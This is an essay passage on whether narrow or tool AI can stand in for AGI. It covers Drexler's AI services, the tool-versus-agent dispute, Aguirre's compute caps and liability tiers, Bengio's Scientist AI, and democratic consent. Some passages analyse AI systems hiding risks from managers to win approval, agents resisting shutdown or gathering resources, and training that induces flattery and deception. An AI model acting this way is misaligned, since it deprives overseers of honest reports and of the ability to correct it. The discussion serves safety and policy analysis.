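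According to ECMWF (2025), AIFS beats the best physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including predictions of tropical cyclone paths. It also uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. Using less energy matters because forecasters need many forecasts at once, each starting from slightly different conditions. If most of them predict a storm, a storm is likely. A later version of AIFS produces 51 forecasts this way, more than ten times faster than the physics-based system.

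The AI model still depends on physics. Its forecast starts from a picture of the current atmosphere, which a physics-based system builds from the latest observations. Its training data also came from physics-based modelling. Most AI weather models depend on ERA5, ECMWF's own reconstruction of past weather (Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan, *ECMWF Newsletter #183*). Models of this kind can also produce impossible results, such as negative rainfall, which forecasters have to correct (*An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025)). ECMWF is therefore exploring hybrids of AI and physics-based methods.

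These comparisons test AI forecasting systems against physics-based ones, and none of them includes a general-purpose model. They show that a narrow system can lead its field at very low cost, but not by how much it would beat Astra or Gemini. A general-purpose model asked for next week's weather would do best to look up a forecast from a system like AIFS.

### What separates the two fields

Ease of checking does not explain the difference. Lean can check a proof within minutes or hours, and anyone can check a weather forecast on the day it covers. Both fields give a learning system plenty of clear feedback, as did the blind contest that AlphaFold won.

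The form of the information probably matters more. Mathematicians write in words and symbols, which language models already learn from, and a technique from one branch of mathematics may solve a problem in another. More books would add little to weather data, which is a huge table of temperatures, pressures and winds, or to data on protein structures.

The two fields also involve different kinds of work. Forecasters ask the same question several times a day, so it is worth building a system that answers only that question and is as cheap as possible to run. A research mathematician's next problem may look nothing like the last one. AlphaProof could attempt any problem that people had written in Lean, but a researcher also has to read the literature, decide what is worth proving and explain the result, which a model that handles only proofs cannot do.

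### What narrow systems alone would miss

We can reasonably expect narrow systems to provide the benefits of AGI wherever people repeatedly need the same kind of prediction and have a large archive of past answers. For example, better storm warnings are very valuable, and they did not require a general-purpose model.

Specialised systems offer much less hope for open-ended research. If the world had stopped at specialised systems in 2024, mathematicians would have had AlphaProof, which was impressive but had notable limits on other kinds of hard problem, as its makers acknowledged when they published the method in *Nature* in 2025. Further work might have improved it a great deal by now. But nobody has shown a purely specialised system that can do what general-purpose models did in 2026, and even AlphaProof relied on Gemini to translate its training problems. A network of many specialists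 might do better than any one of them, but it would need some way to handle problems that fall between their specialities.

The immediate loss would be small, because the new theorems have few uses so far. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results, but had no doubt that some would come once people understood the ideas. The long-term loss could be large, because the biggest gains in the growth models of Jones and others come from speeding up research, and the evidence from mathematics suggests that narrow systems fall furthest behind in research.

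That is a drawback of giving up general-purpose models, which means giving up more than AGI. The model that won gold in 2025 and the one that disproved Erdős's conjecture were both general-purpose, and few people would call the first one AGI. If the public refused AGI but kept models like these, it would keep much of their mathematics. It would then have to decide how much more capable such models may become, a decision it would avoid by rejecting all general-purpose models.

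## Drexler's proposal for many specialised services in place of one general agent

A specialised system like AlphaProof can do only part of a mathematician's work. A collection of them could do more if something assigned each task to the right system and built a new one whenever none fitted. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed such a collection for every kind of work and called it *comprehensive AI services* (CAIS). Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

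Many people who worried about advanced AI at the time imagined a single program that would improve itself, pursue its own goals and become more powerful than humanity. Drexler accepted that someone might build such an agent, but he argued that nobody would need one, because services could do everything useful that it could.

### Services that build other services

A service, in Drexler's sense, performs a limited task with limited time and resources. One of his main examples is a translation program, which might improve by learning chemistry, history and psychology, since people write about all of them, but would still only translate. If its developers train it for both quality and efficiency, the training penalises any computation it uses for something else. Stronger training should therefore keep it closer to its task, even if it has learned a great deal about other subjects.

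Drexler then applies this to AI research. AI can gradually automate the tasks that people do, including those that make up AI research, such as designing chips, testing training methods and searching for better network designs. Progress might become extremely fast without any program having to rewrite itself. Some systems would build others, and people could test the new ones before using them.

The collection becomes comprehensive because one of its services develops new ones. Drexler pictures all possible tasks on a map, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a patch of the map, and broader services cover larger patches. When a request falls in a gap, a development service builds a new service to cover it, which makes the first request of that kind slow and expensive. Tasks differ in so many ways that the map would need far more than two dimensions, but software can search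 such maps quickly. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, already used a similar search to recommend products from among billions.

Drexler also argues that services need not have dangerous goals. An agent with an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible, has reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, because both would help it make more money. These reasons mostly disappear when the goal has limits. A service that has to design a bridge by Friday on a fixed budget would do its job worse if it spent time acquiring data centres. Many such services also don't automatically form a single agent, since some can compete with others or check them for mistakes.

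### How services might run a factory

Drexler discusses engineering design and running a chemical plant separately. Together, the two discussions suggest how a company might design and run a factory that makes battery solvent.

| Stage | What the services do | Where the job ends |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Question the managers and turn their answers into a specification, with an output, a budget and emission limits | When the managers approve the specification |
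| Design | Generate layouts, simulate them and score them; separate services handle the chemistry, the building and the electronics | After delivering a few designs |
| Review | Look for faults and predict what neighbours and regulators would object to | After reporting on each design |
| Operation | Adjust valves, predict breakdowns and order supplies | At the limits of one set of equipment or one budget |
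| New problems | Build whatever is missing, such as a detector for an unexpected impurity | When the new service passes its tests |

The managers choose among the designs and remain in charge of strategy. The service that controls the valves must react in a fraction of a second, but a decision to double the factory's output can wait. Drexler argues that a company would gain little by handing such decisions to an AI system, because a system good enough to make them could instead offer the managers several excellent options.

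The managers also need honest advice, which depends on how the developers score the design service. Suppose a layout would earn £10 million if the company built it, and the managers are 50% likely to choose it. If the developers score the service on the money the company earns, the expected score is £5 million. Hiding a risk might make the managers 90% likely to choose the layout, which would raise the expected score to £9 million. If the developers instead score the service on what the layout would earn once chosen, the score is £10 million either way, and deceiving the managers doesn't raise it. Drexler admits that competition may still favour bad advice, since a company can often sell more advice by making it appealing.

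No service in the factory has the job of increasing profits indefinitely. In Drexler's scheme, a coordinating service handles trade-offs between goals, such as whether to use a cheaper raw material that might damage the reactor. This service has to take more into account than any of the others, so it is probably the hardest to keep within limits.

### The older dispute over tools and agents

People had argued about such limits before Drexler's report. In 2012 Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a good route and shows it to the driver, who is free to ignore it. An agent would work out the route and then drive. Karnofsky thought that even an extremely capable AI could be a tool, which would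 calculate and explain which action would best achieve some result but would not take that action itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that Google Maps is a misleading example because people know what they want from a route and can understand the answer. A plan to cure a disease might have far more consequences than anyone could read about, so the program would have to select which to mention. Selecting well would depend on what people care about, and nobody knew how to build that into a machine reliably. If the program selected badly, people could approve a plan without understanding it, and their approval would provide little protection.

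The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that people would turn tools into agents even if tools were safer. A trading program that waits for a person to approve each order will lose money to one that does not. Agents may also learn faster because they can choose their own experiments and data, while a tool has to learn from whatever people give it.

Drexler's proposal partly avoids Gwern's objection because it permits agents, provided that their tasks are limited. The valve controller acts without asking anyone, so it doesn't slow the factory down. Companies have since built agents much as Gwern predicted. But Drexler would still count Astra's booking of a tennis court as a service, because the task is limited. The evidence so far supports Gwern about autonomy, but it doesn't show that competition also pushes companies towards AI with open-ended goals.

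### Ngo's objections

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the proposal with Drexler several times and remained sceptical. Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) argues that the more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make safe, but that weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

Ngo doubted that complex work divides neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he couldn't see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the comments. Drexler argues in his report that organisations divide complex work all the time. The manager of a chemical plant, for example, needs only a little of what the chemists and accountants know. Even a network trained as a single system may learn to divide its work, as one translation model did by sending fragments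 of sentences to different small networks within it. But that example also supports Ngo, who accepted that a capable AI might have parts but thought that parts people had specified and could understand would perform worse than parts that emerged in training.

His objection that has held up best is that people use the same mental abilities for most of their tasks. If many services need to read, reason and plan, it is cheaper to build those abilities once, in one system that can pick up new tasks quickly.

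Ngo's other main worry was that people would drop out of decision-making. Once a chief executive cannot improve on an AI's advice, the company has no reason to keep one, and it might give the combined system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats, but he expects leaders to keep their authority because few would willingly give it up. It is plausible that leaders would resist, but shareholders could replace them, or rivals without chief executives could put their companies out of business.

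Ngo worried most about the coordinating service. It would need to understand the world broadly and carry out plans over long periods, so it might become the kind of agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. Drexler's fullest answer came later, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which models the coordination on human institutions. Several AI systems propose competing plans, others criticise them, people choose, and separate systems carry out limited parts of the plan. Similarly, no single person understands a whole space programme, yet "human-built spacecraft reach the Moon". This would work for a company willing to let people choose, but there would still be commercial pressure to stop asking them.

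### What AI researchers expected in 2018

Others shared Drexler's expectation that separate systems would take over most work before any single system could. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018, with 164 complete responses. Respondents estimated when AI could do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. Some questions were about AI systems collectively, which the researchers classed as narrow and linked to Drexler's model. Others were about one broadly capable system.

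| Share of paid tasks | Type of system | Median years until a 10% chance | Until a 50% chance | Until a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Narrow | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% | Narrow | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | Broad | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% | Narrow | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% | Broad | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The median respondent gave even odds that AI systems could together do 90% of paid tasks by 2043, and that a single system could do so by about 2051. People at the conference on human-level AI expected these milestones sooner than other respondents did.

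These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, and their categories are as outdated as their dates. The phrase "AI systems collectively" does not exclude a general system, so the forecasts for narrow AI covered AI of any kind. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also did not ask about a broad system that could do only half of paid tasks, because they did not think one was feasible. General-purpose models such as Astra turned out to be broad but incomplete in this way.

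### Drexler's forecast and the AI of 2026

Drexler made the same mistake about generality. His report called generality "a challenge, not a default" for AI, and he found it hard to imagine a single system that generalised across all human knowledge. Within weeks of the report, OpenAI published GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model.

General models won largely because of cost, according to *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 post. Its author had understood Drexler to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. That makes sense when training takes little compute. But if good performance takes 10²⁵ operations, training separate models for a thousand tasks takes 10²⁸. Because tasks share abilities, as Ngo pointed out, a company can instead use 10²⁵ operations to train one general model and then adapt it to each task with comparatively little extra compute.

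Drexler was more accurate about how people would develop and use AI. Companies sell it as a service, and they mostly deploy models in a fixed form after training. AI systems also build tools for other AI systems, as Claude did with its new kernel for Lean, without anyone having to create a program that rewrote itself.

It is harder to say whether he was right that there would be many AI systems. One reader of the 2023 post objected that the world had "three big labs with three big foundation models", whose copies had the same memories and mostly the same values. The author replied that each copy of GPT-4 was still a limited service, and that nobody had yet seen the copies coordinate. Copies of general-purpose models now work together, and OpenAI used 10,000 agents for its Navier–Stokes proof. But the company had set the problem, so this is not evidence that such a team would pursue a goal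 of its own.

Using copies of one model weakens one of Drexler's safeguards, because he relied on different systems to check one another. If two independent reviewers each miss one fault in ten, they will both miss only one fault in a hundred. But a second reviewer that is a copy of the first may miss the same faults and add almost nothing. A company can reduce this problem by using models from different developers, though there are only a few leading developers to choose from.

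Drexler has admitted much of this. In 2023 he wrote that language models had gone far beyond anything he had anticipated, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He still saw no good argument for building powerful, unified ones. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) describes generality as a speciality of its own. Large models would understand requests and coordinate the work, and smaller ones would supply detailed knowledge. His example is Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

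Drexler's proposal fits drug discovery, where Isomorphic Labs combines agents with specialised predictors. It fits mathematics less well, since most of OpenAI's October results needed only a single agent.

### Societies of specialists and their cost

Some researchers still want to replace the large general models rather than use them as coordinators. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, propose "societies" of small language models, each superhuman in a single field. These models would have perhaps 3 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), whereas the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. If a user asked about a new medicine, a small general-purpose model would split up the question, send the parts to specialist models in law and biochemistry, and combine their answers.

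Belova and colleagues would build the specialists' training data from organised knowledge instead of text from the whole internet. One source is a *knowledge graph*, a database of facts and the links between them. A medical graph might record that one drug blocks an enzyme and that the same enzyme breaks down a second drug. A program can follow those links to write a question about taking the two drugs together, along with the correct reasoning. Belova and colleagues expect many such examples to teach a small model to reason about its field as well as recall facts.

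Belova and colleagues argue that answering users now takes more energy than training does, and that models which reason at length use orders of magnitude more energy per answer. In a society of specialists, only those that a question requires would run, which they expect to cut the energy used for answers by orders of magnitude, enough for some systems to run on a phone.

The computation a language model does for each word grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters it uses, so a specialist model with 10 billion parameters needs about a fiftieth as much as a model that uses 500 billion. The gap is smaller for the many large models that use only some of their parameters at a time. It also shrinks if matching one good answer from the large model takes several specialists or several attempts.

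Drexler makes a similar argument about training. The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. A larger model needs proportionally more text, so the computation grows with the square of the model's size. The computation that trains one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. Those 10,000 models would have 100 times as many parameters in total, although each would use some of its parameters to learn the same grammar and common sense.

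These sums leave out people's time. Someone who knows the field has to choose the training data for each specialist model and check the results, and few such experts also know how to train models. Drexler thinks this is why companies found it easier to keep enlarging general models. He expects AI assistants to do more of this work, which would make specialist models cheaper but also make them depend on general-purpose models.

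Belova and colleagues support their case with scientific problems on which specialised systems beat general ones. That advantage no longer holds in mathematics, but they think language models reason well in mathematics and programming because those fields already have rigorous formal languages, and poorly in fields that don't. Their proposal therefore depends on how well specialised systems do in fields without such languages, such as medicine and law. A fair test would give a society of specialised systems and a general model like Astra the same budget and the same cases.

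### Whether a complete set of services is AGI

If AGI means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, a complete set of services is AGI. Drexler more or less agrees. He writes that the "C" in CAIS is "effectively equivalent" to the "G" in AGI, and that the main difference is that he does not assume a single, unified agent. The answer is less certain under OpenAI's Charter, which requires "highly autonomous systems". Services that leave the important choices to people might outperform humans at most work and still not qualify.

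An incomplete set of services can be narrow. AlphaFold, the mammogram reader Transpara and the weather model AIFS cover three fields, and a hundred more systems like them would still leave most tasks uncovered. The set becomes general when it gains a coordinator that can understand any request and a service that can build whatever is missing, both of which need broad abilities. Biomni uses a language model as its coordinator, and even Belova and colleagues would use a small general-purpose model.

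Drexler's proposal therefore gives little support to the claim that narrow AI can transform the world without AGI. It describes how an economy might do without a general agent while still relying on general ability.

The distinction is more useful to a public deciding what to refuse. Someone who fears a machine that nobody can switch off could reject the single agent, accept the services and give up few of the benefits. But the services would also make the agent easier to build, and Drexler thought someone probably would build it "unless actively prevented". He saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. Even without the agent, criminals could misuse the services, and companies could use them to make products more addictive.

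Limiting the size of models would not be enough to enforce a decision not to build AGI. Drexler warned in 2025 that a coordinating model could direct enormous resources while having little ability of its own, and the specialists under it could each be small and cheap to train. A regulator who tested each model separately might find none that counted as AGI, even if a company had combined them into a system that did.

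## Aguirre's proposal to build tools and stop short of AGI

One way to catch a general system built from small models is to regulate everything that goes into it. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has proposed rules that would do this. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that governments should stop companies from building AGI and superintelligence until people know how to control them and have decided together they want them. In the meantime, companies would build what he calls Tool AI.

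Tool AI is broader than narrow AI because it includes general-purpose models about as capable as ordinary professionals, as long as people reliably control them. So if Tool AI turned out to be enough, that would not show that narrow AI is enough.

### Why Aguirre locates the danger in the overlap

Aguirre reads "AGI" as *autonomous* general intelligence. Autonomy is the ability to act independently, generality is the range of tasks a system can do or learn, and intelligence is how well it does them. "Full" AGI would have all three and perform essentially every mental task at least as well as top human experts, which no single person can do.

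People keep some control over systems that lack one of these properties. Nobody can predict every move of a champion chess program, but people know it will only play chess. A highly intelligent general model that only answers questions needs a person to act on its advice. A system with all three properties could do a person's whole job and also plan ways around attempts to stop it.

Like Ngo, Aguirre expects competition to make people hand over control, until a chief executive only approves whatever the AI suggests. AGI could also design better versions of itself. He compares running such a system to running a company where everyone else works a hundred times faster than the boss, and controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors.

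These analogies prove less than he suggests. A laptop does billions of calculations in the blink of an eye, and its owner still controls it. Speed and complexity are dangerous mainly when a system also pursues goals that conflict with its owner's. Aguirre writes that the impossibility of controlling superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact", but concedes in a footnote that the formal results are less thorough than this implies. He also hopes that some carefully built general system could be provably safe. His case for a ban therefore depends on nobody yet knowing how to build such a system.

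### The four measures

The plan begins with counting compute. Companies would report any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train or that runs at more than 10¹⁸ operations a second. The compute total for each output would include every calculation that could have changed it, such as running the model, training it, and training any other model that supplied its data. The count would stop only where a person has significantly changed the material.

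This largely answers Drexler's worry about systems made of many small parts, because dividing one large model into a thousand small ones would not lower the total. Oddly, the software in Waymo's taxis would also inherit Gemini's training compute, because Waymo used Gemini to train one of its driving networks. If Gemini exceeded the legal limit, the taxi software would too, even though it can only drive.

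Governments would then set that limit. Aguirre proposes starting with caps of 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations a second for running a system. He thinks governments could enforce them because few companies make the hardware. One firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Each chip can hold a secret key for signing messages and can require a current licence to run. Inspectors could also check where a chip is by timing its replies. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that returns a signed message within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the inspector's station.

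The third measure is strict liability for systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Someone harmed by such a system would only have to prove that it caused the harm, whereas ordinary American rules would usually also require proof that a company was at fault. Every company responsible for the system would be liable, and executives could face personal penalties for gross negligence. Developers could return to the ordinary rules by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable, or that it used at most about a tenth of the capped compute.

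The law already treats explosives and wild animals this way. But a lawsuit is little use after a catastrophe that no company could pay for, and Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale harm. He wants liability mainly because governments could introduce it faster than the fourth measure, a set of tiered safety rules.

| Tier | Type of system | Before training | Before release |
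|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | No requirements | No requirements |
| 1 | Strong in one, such as AlphaFold | No requirements | Depends on the risk and the use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Register with the government | Independent audits and evidence that major harm is unlikely |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, including an off switch that nobody can remove |
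| 4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide for aircraft. He hopes that mathematical proof can eventually provide the reason, an approach that Max Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and others have explored. Claude's proof about its new kernel for Lean shows that AI can now help with such work. However, proving that people will know when to use an off switch is harder than proving that the switch works.

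When Aguirre published the essay in March 2025, he knew of no example of full AGI. GPT-6 Astra is not full AGI either, but it may well belong in tier 3, because it is general, solves research-level mathematics, and carries out long tasks by itself. OpenAI could reply that Astra's score of 41.4% on AutomationBench is too low to show strong autonomy. If regulators rejected that argument, Aguirre's plan would require a licence for a product people already use.

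### Which models the caps would catch

The largest training run in Epoch AI's published findings is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, half the training cap. The newest models are probably larger, but their developers have not published figures. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations "probably" to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly also to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so a run on that trend would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ by July 2026. The largest models of 2026 therefore probably exceed the cap, although nobody outside the companies can say for certain which ones do.

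More models would lose the automatic exemption from strict liability, which would apply only below a threshold set at 10²⁶ operations or lower. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would pass 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027.

Aguirre acknowledges that compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI got better results by using more compute in the later stages of training. A cap set between the two models' compute totals would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model without being markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI sometimes has to estimate a model's compute from its test scores. Aguirre's reporting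 rules would at least replace those estimates with actual figures.

A fixed cap also becomes less effective as methods improve. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of language models, training that took 10²⁷ operations in March 2025 would take about 2 × 10²⁶ now. He accepts that governments might have to keep lowering the cap, and that limiting compute might eventually stop being useful.

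The cap on running speed appears far too loose. It matches Aguirre's estimate of the compute o3, an earlier OpenAI model, needed to solve visual puzzles as fast as people do, but his figures for running models look too high. He says GPT-4 used 560 trillion operations for each token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. A language model does roughly two operations per token for every parameter it uses, so GPT-4 would have needed 280 trillion parameters, yet Aguirre himself says models have at most trillions.

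A comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, another LessWrong post, suggests that a model trained with 10²⁷ operations might use 1.2 trillion parameters at a time. Producing 100 tokens a second would then take 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, not counting those needed to read its input. About 400,000 copies could work together under the cap, 40 times the number of agents OpenAI used for its Navier–Stokes proof.

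### Whether tools can deliver almost everything

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay, Aguirre argues that Tool AI can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". The world already has millions of talented scientists, he writes, so it should give them better tools instead of building a million digital geniuses. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre, has made a similar case, citing AlphaFold and self-driving cars. Both are useful narrow systems, but people hope for much more from AGI, including cures, abundant energy and rapid economic growth.

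Specialised systems have contributed to promising drugs but have not yet delivered cures. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) argues that AI will have to reason across biomedical knowledge for days to months at a time and learn from the sparse, delayed results of laboratory and clinical tests. That seems to require more breadth than AlphaFold has, but it may not require AGI in Aguirre's sense, because scientists still choose the experiments in Zitnik's scheme.

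Several groups are connecting broad reasoning systems to automated laboratories. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), the British research agency ARIA sees only "early shoots" of this so far. Aguirre admits that cures would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". He answers that people can still build AGI later, once they can do it safely, and that almost everyone will benefit then. That benefit would come too late for people who die of a curable disease in the meantime.

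Specialised systems might help with energy. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that they had trained a narrow system to control the magnets that hold hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. That problem suits specialised AI for some of the same reasons protein folding did, since it has a clear objective and a good simulation to learn from. But no fusion plant yet sells electricity. Engineers would still have to design a plant that makes more power than it uses, get permission to build it and build it. A broader system might help with the design, but even with AGI the plant would take time to build.

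Growth depends on how much of the work people keep for themselves. In the weak-links models, narrow systems would have to cover nearly all tasks, including research, before growth accelerated sharply, and no collection of them covers nearly that much. Aguirre's general-purpose tools could cover more, but he wants people to make the important decisions, so human attention would become the bottleneck. If people kept a tenth of the work, output could rise at most tenfold under the formula 1/(1 − *s*). Spread over 40 years, that is about 6% a year, which is much faster than rich countries grow today but far short of the explosive growth that some forecasters expect.

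The claim about "almost everything" is therefore more plausible if people are willing to wait and the tools are broad. So it matters whether a system can be broad and highly intelligent without being an agent.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build such a system. LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. Its Scientist AI is meant to be as intelligent as possible, with no goals of its own and little ability to act. People would ask it how likely a statement on any subject is to be true, and it would answer with a probability.

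*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's training can give AI models goals nobody intended. Models learn from human writing, which may teach them to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward them for answers that people like, which encourages flattery and perhaps deception.

If thousands of web pages say that a herbal tea cures migraines, an ordinary language model might learn to repeat the claim. Scientist AI would instead learn from data recording only that certain people made the claim on certain dates, and would treat the claim itself as a hypothesis. A component called the Explainer would generate possible explanations for the evidence, such as that the tea works or that its sellers wrote the pages. The predictor would estimate each explanation's probability and use those estimates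 in its answer, so users could inspect the reasoning.

The training must also ignore the effects of the system's answers. If developers rewarded a model whenever its forecasts about banks came true, it might learn to predict that a healthy bank would collapse, because a frightening forecast can make customers withdraw their money and cause the collapse. Scientist AI would train on a fixed set of data, with no reward for what happened after it gave an answer. It could still predict that a forecast would start a panic, but training would not favor forecasts that did so. A separate guardrail would withhold an answer if the predictor estimated that giving it was too likely to cause harm.

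Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the highest proportion of dangerous predictors at any level of performance on the training objective, before training favours some over others. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that proportion. If one predictor in a trillion were dangerous and training made dangerous predictors a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a billion.

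Nobody has measured either number. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a harmful plan would require the predictor to underestimate danger on many separate questions in a coordinated way. They argue that *C* is small because training never rewards harmful effects. The argument about *R* is strongest if errors are independent, but in a neural network one error about what is safe could distort thousands of answers. Bengio and colleagues propose experiments to test their assumptions.

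A safe predictor can also become part of an unsafe agent. Someone could write a short program that uses Scientist AI to identify which of a thousand actions would probably make the most money, carries out that action, and repeats the process. The combined system would have a goal even though the predictor has none. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees do not prevent this, and LawZero's guardrail would help only if the person running the program left it in place.

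Aguirre acknowledges that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that people cannot easily make autonomous. He suggests limiting its ability to plan or making it avoid questions about what to do. His rules exempt a "passive" system only if it would stay passive after modest changes. Scientist AI might not meet that condition, which would leave it in the same tier as the agents it is meant to replace. It would also be illegal under his rules if training it took more than 10²⁷ operations.

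LawZero made progress in 2026, mostly in theory and funding. It published the safety case in July and announced later that month that Nvidia had donated computing resources (LawZero (2026)). On 16 September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero (2026)), a large sum for an organisation that began with $40 million. But the safety case does not include a finished method for separating claims from facts in the training data. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

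They will first be used to monitor other companies' AI, such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions that seem too dangerous. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero says it is now also researching agents built on the predictor. Scientist AI offers people who reject AGI a coherent alternative to narrow AI, but no working system exists yet, and its makers expect it to operate alongside agents.

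### Narrow systems that are dangerous

Aguirre's three properties help us judge whether people might lose control of an AI, but they are much less useful for judging what people might do with an AI they control. For example, a specialised biology model could be narrow and passive and still help someone cause an epidemic. It would be strong only in intelligence, so it would fall into tier 1 and need no approval before training. It might also use too little compute for anyone to report it.

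Aguirre acknowledges this gap in a footnote, where he says an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. The exception is sensible, but it requires regulators to judge how much damage each system could do, which is harder than counting operations.

He also warns about fraud by machines that impersonate people and about content designed to manipulate a particular person. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, users can usually remove its safeguards, so Aguirre wants strict limits on what developers may release. A dangerous biological model, once released, would also be as hard to recall as AlphaFold's predictions.

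Aguirre's answer to whether people can manage powerful tools is "a clear...maybe". He thinks people probably can if the tools stay about as capable as the best systems of March 2025, but general-purpose models have already gone well beyond that.

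## Lazar and Pascal on whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI

Aguirre wants people to decide together whether to build AGI, but most of his plan is about how governments could enforce a decision not to build it. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) argue that the public should be the one to decide. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alex Pascal worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. They define AGI as a system that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person, which is a lower bar than Aguirre's.

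Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The leading AI companies openly aim to build AGI.
2. AGI could change economies, politics and culture more than any earlier invention, so its effects would fall on everyone.
3. In a democracy, people govern themselves as equals, so a choice this large belongs to all of them.
4. At present a few people at a few companies are making it, and no company's board can represent everyone whose life AGI would change.
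5. The public should therefore decide whether anyone may pursue AGI, as well as what safety rules to impose.

Lazar and Pascal call permission to pursue AGI, which the public could grant, a "greenlight". They objected that people in 2023 debated only "guardrails", taking for granted that someone would build AGI. In a later set of slides, *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, Lazar says that whether to build it is still under-examined, though "less so now the backlash has begun".

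Nobody disputes that the companies are aiming at AGI, since OpenAI states this goal in its Charter. The claim about boards is also true, but a drug company's board doesn't represent patients either, and few people mind because a regulator protects them. Lazar and Pascal point to November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman and took him back within days under pressure from staff and investors. They conclude that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, their money determines its agenda. That is a good reason for outside control of AI companies. Whether that control should extend to the pursuit of AGI depends on what is special about AGI.

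### Why AGI would need permission when electricity did not

Electricity and the internet changed nearly everyone's life. Governments licensed power companies and paid for much of the early internet, but no public ever voted on whether engineers should pursue either technology. If large effects were enough to require a public decision, the printing press would have required one too, and a cautious majority might have rejected it.

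Lazar and Pascal give a better reason later in the essay. Unlike a power station, AGI could do much of the work of governing, which consists largely of cognitive tasks such as drafting rules and deciding who has broken them. If AGI did these tasks better than most officials, then schools, companies and government agencies would want to hand them over. They might later let it choose their priorities too. Lazar and Pascal expect people to drift into this without deciding to, and fear that the change could be irreversible.

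The possibility of losing control matters because consent includes being able to withdraw it, as *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues about democratic oversight of AI. Voters who dislike what the internet has become can still elect politicians to change the rules. The argument that private projects need the public's permission in advance is therefore strongest when limited to projects that could take away the public's power to change its mind afterwards.

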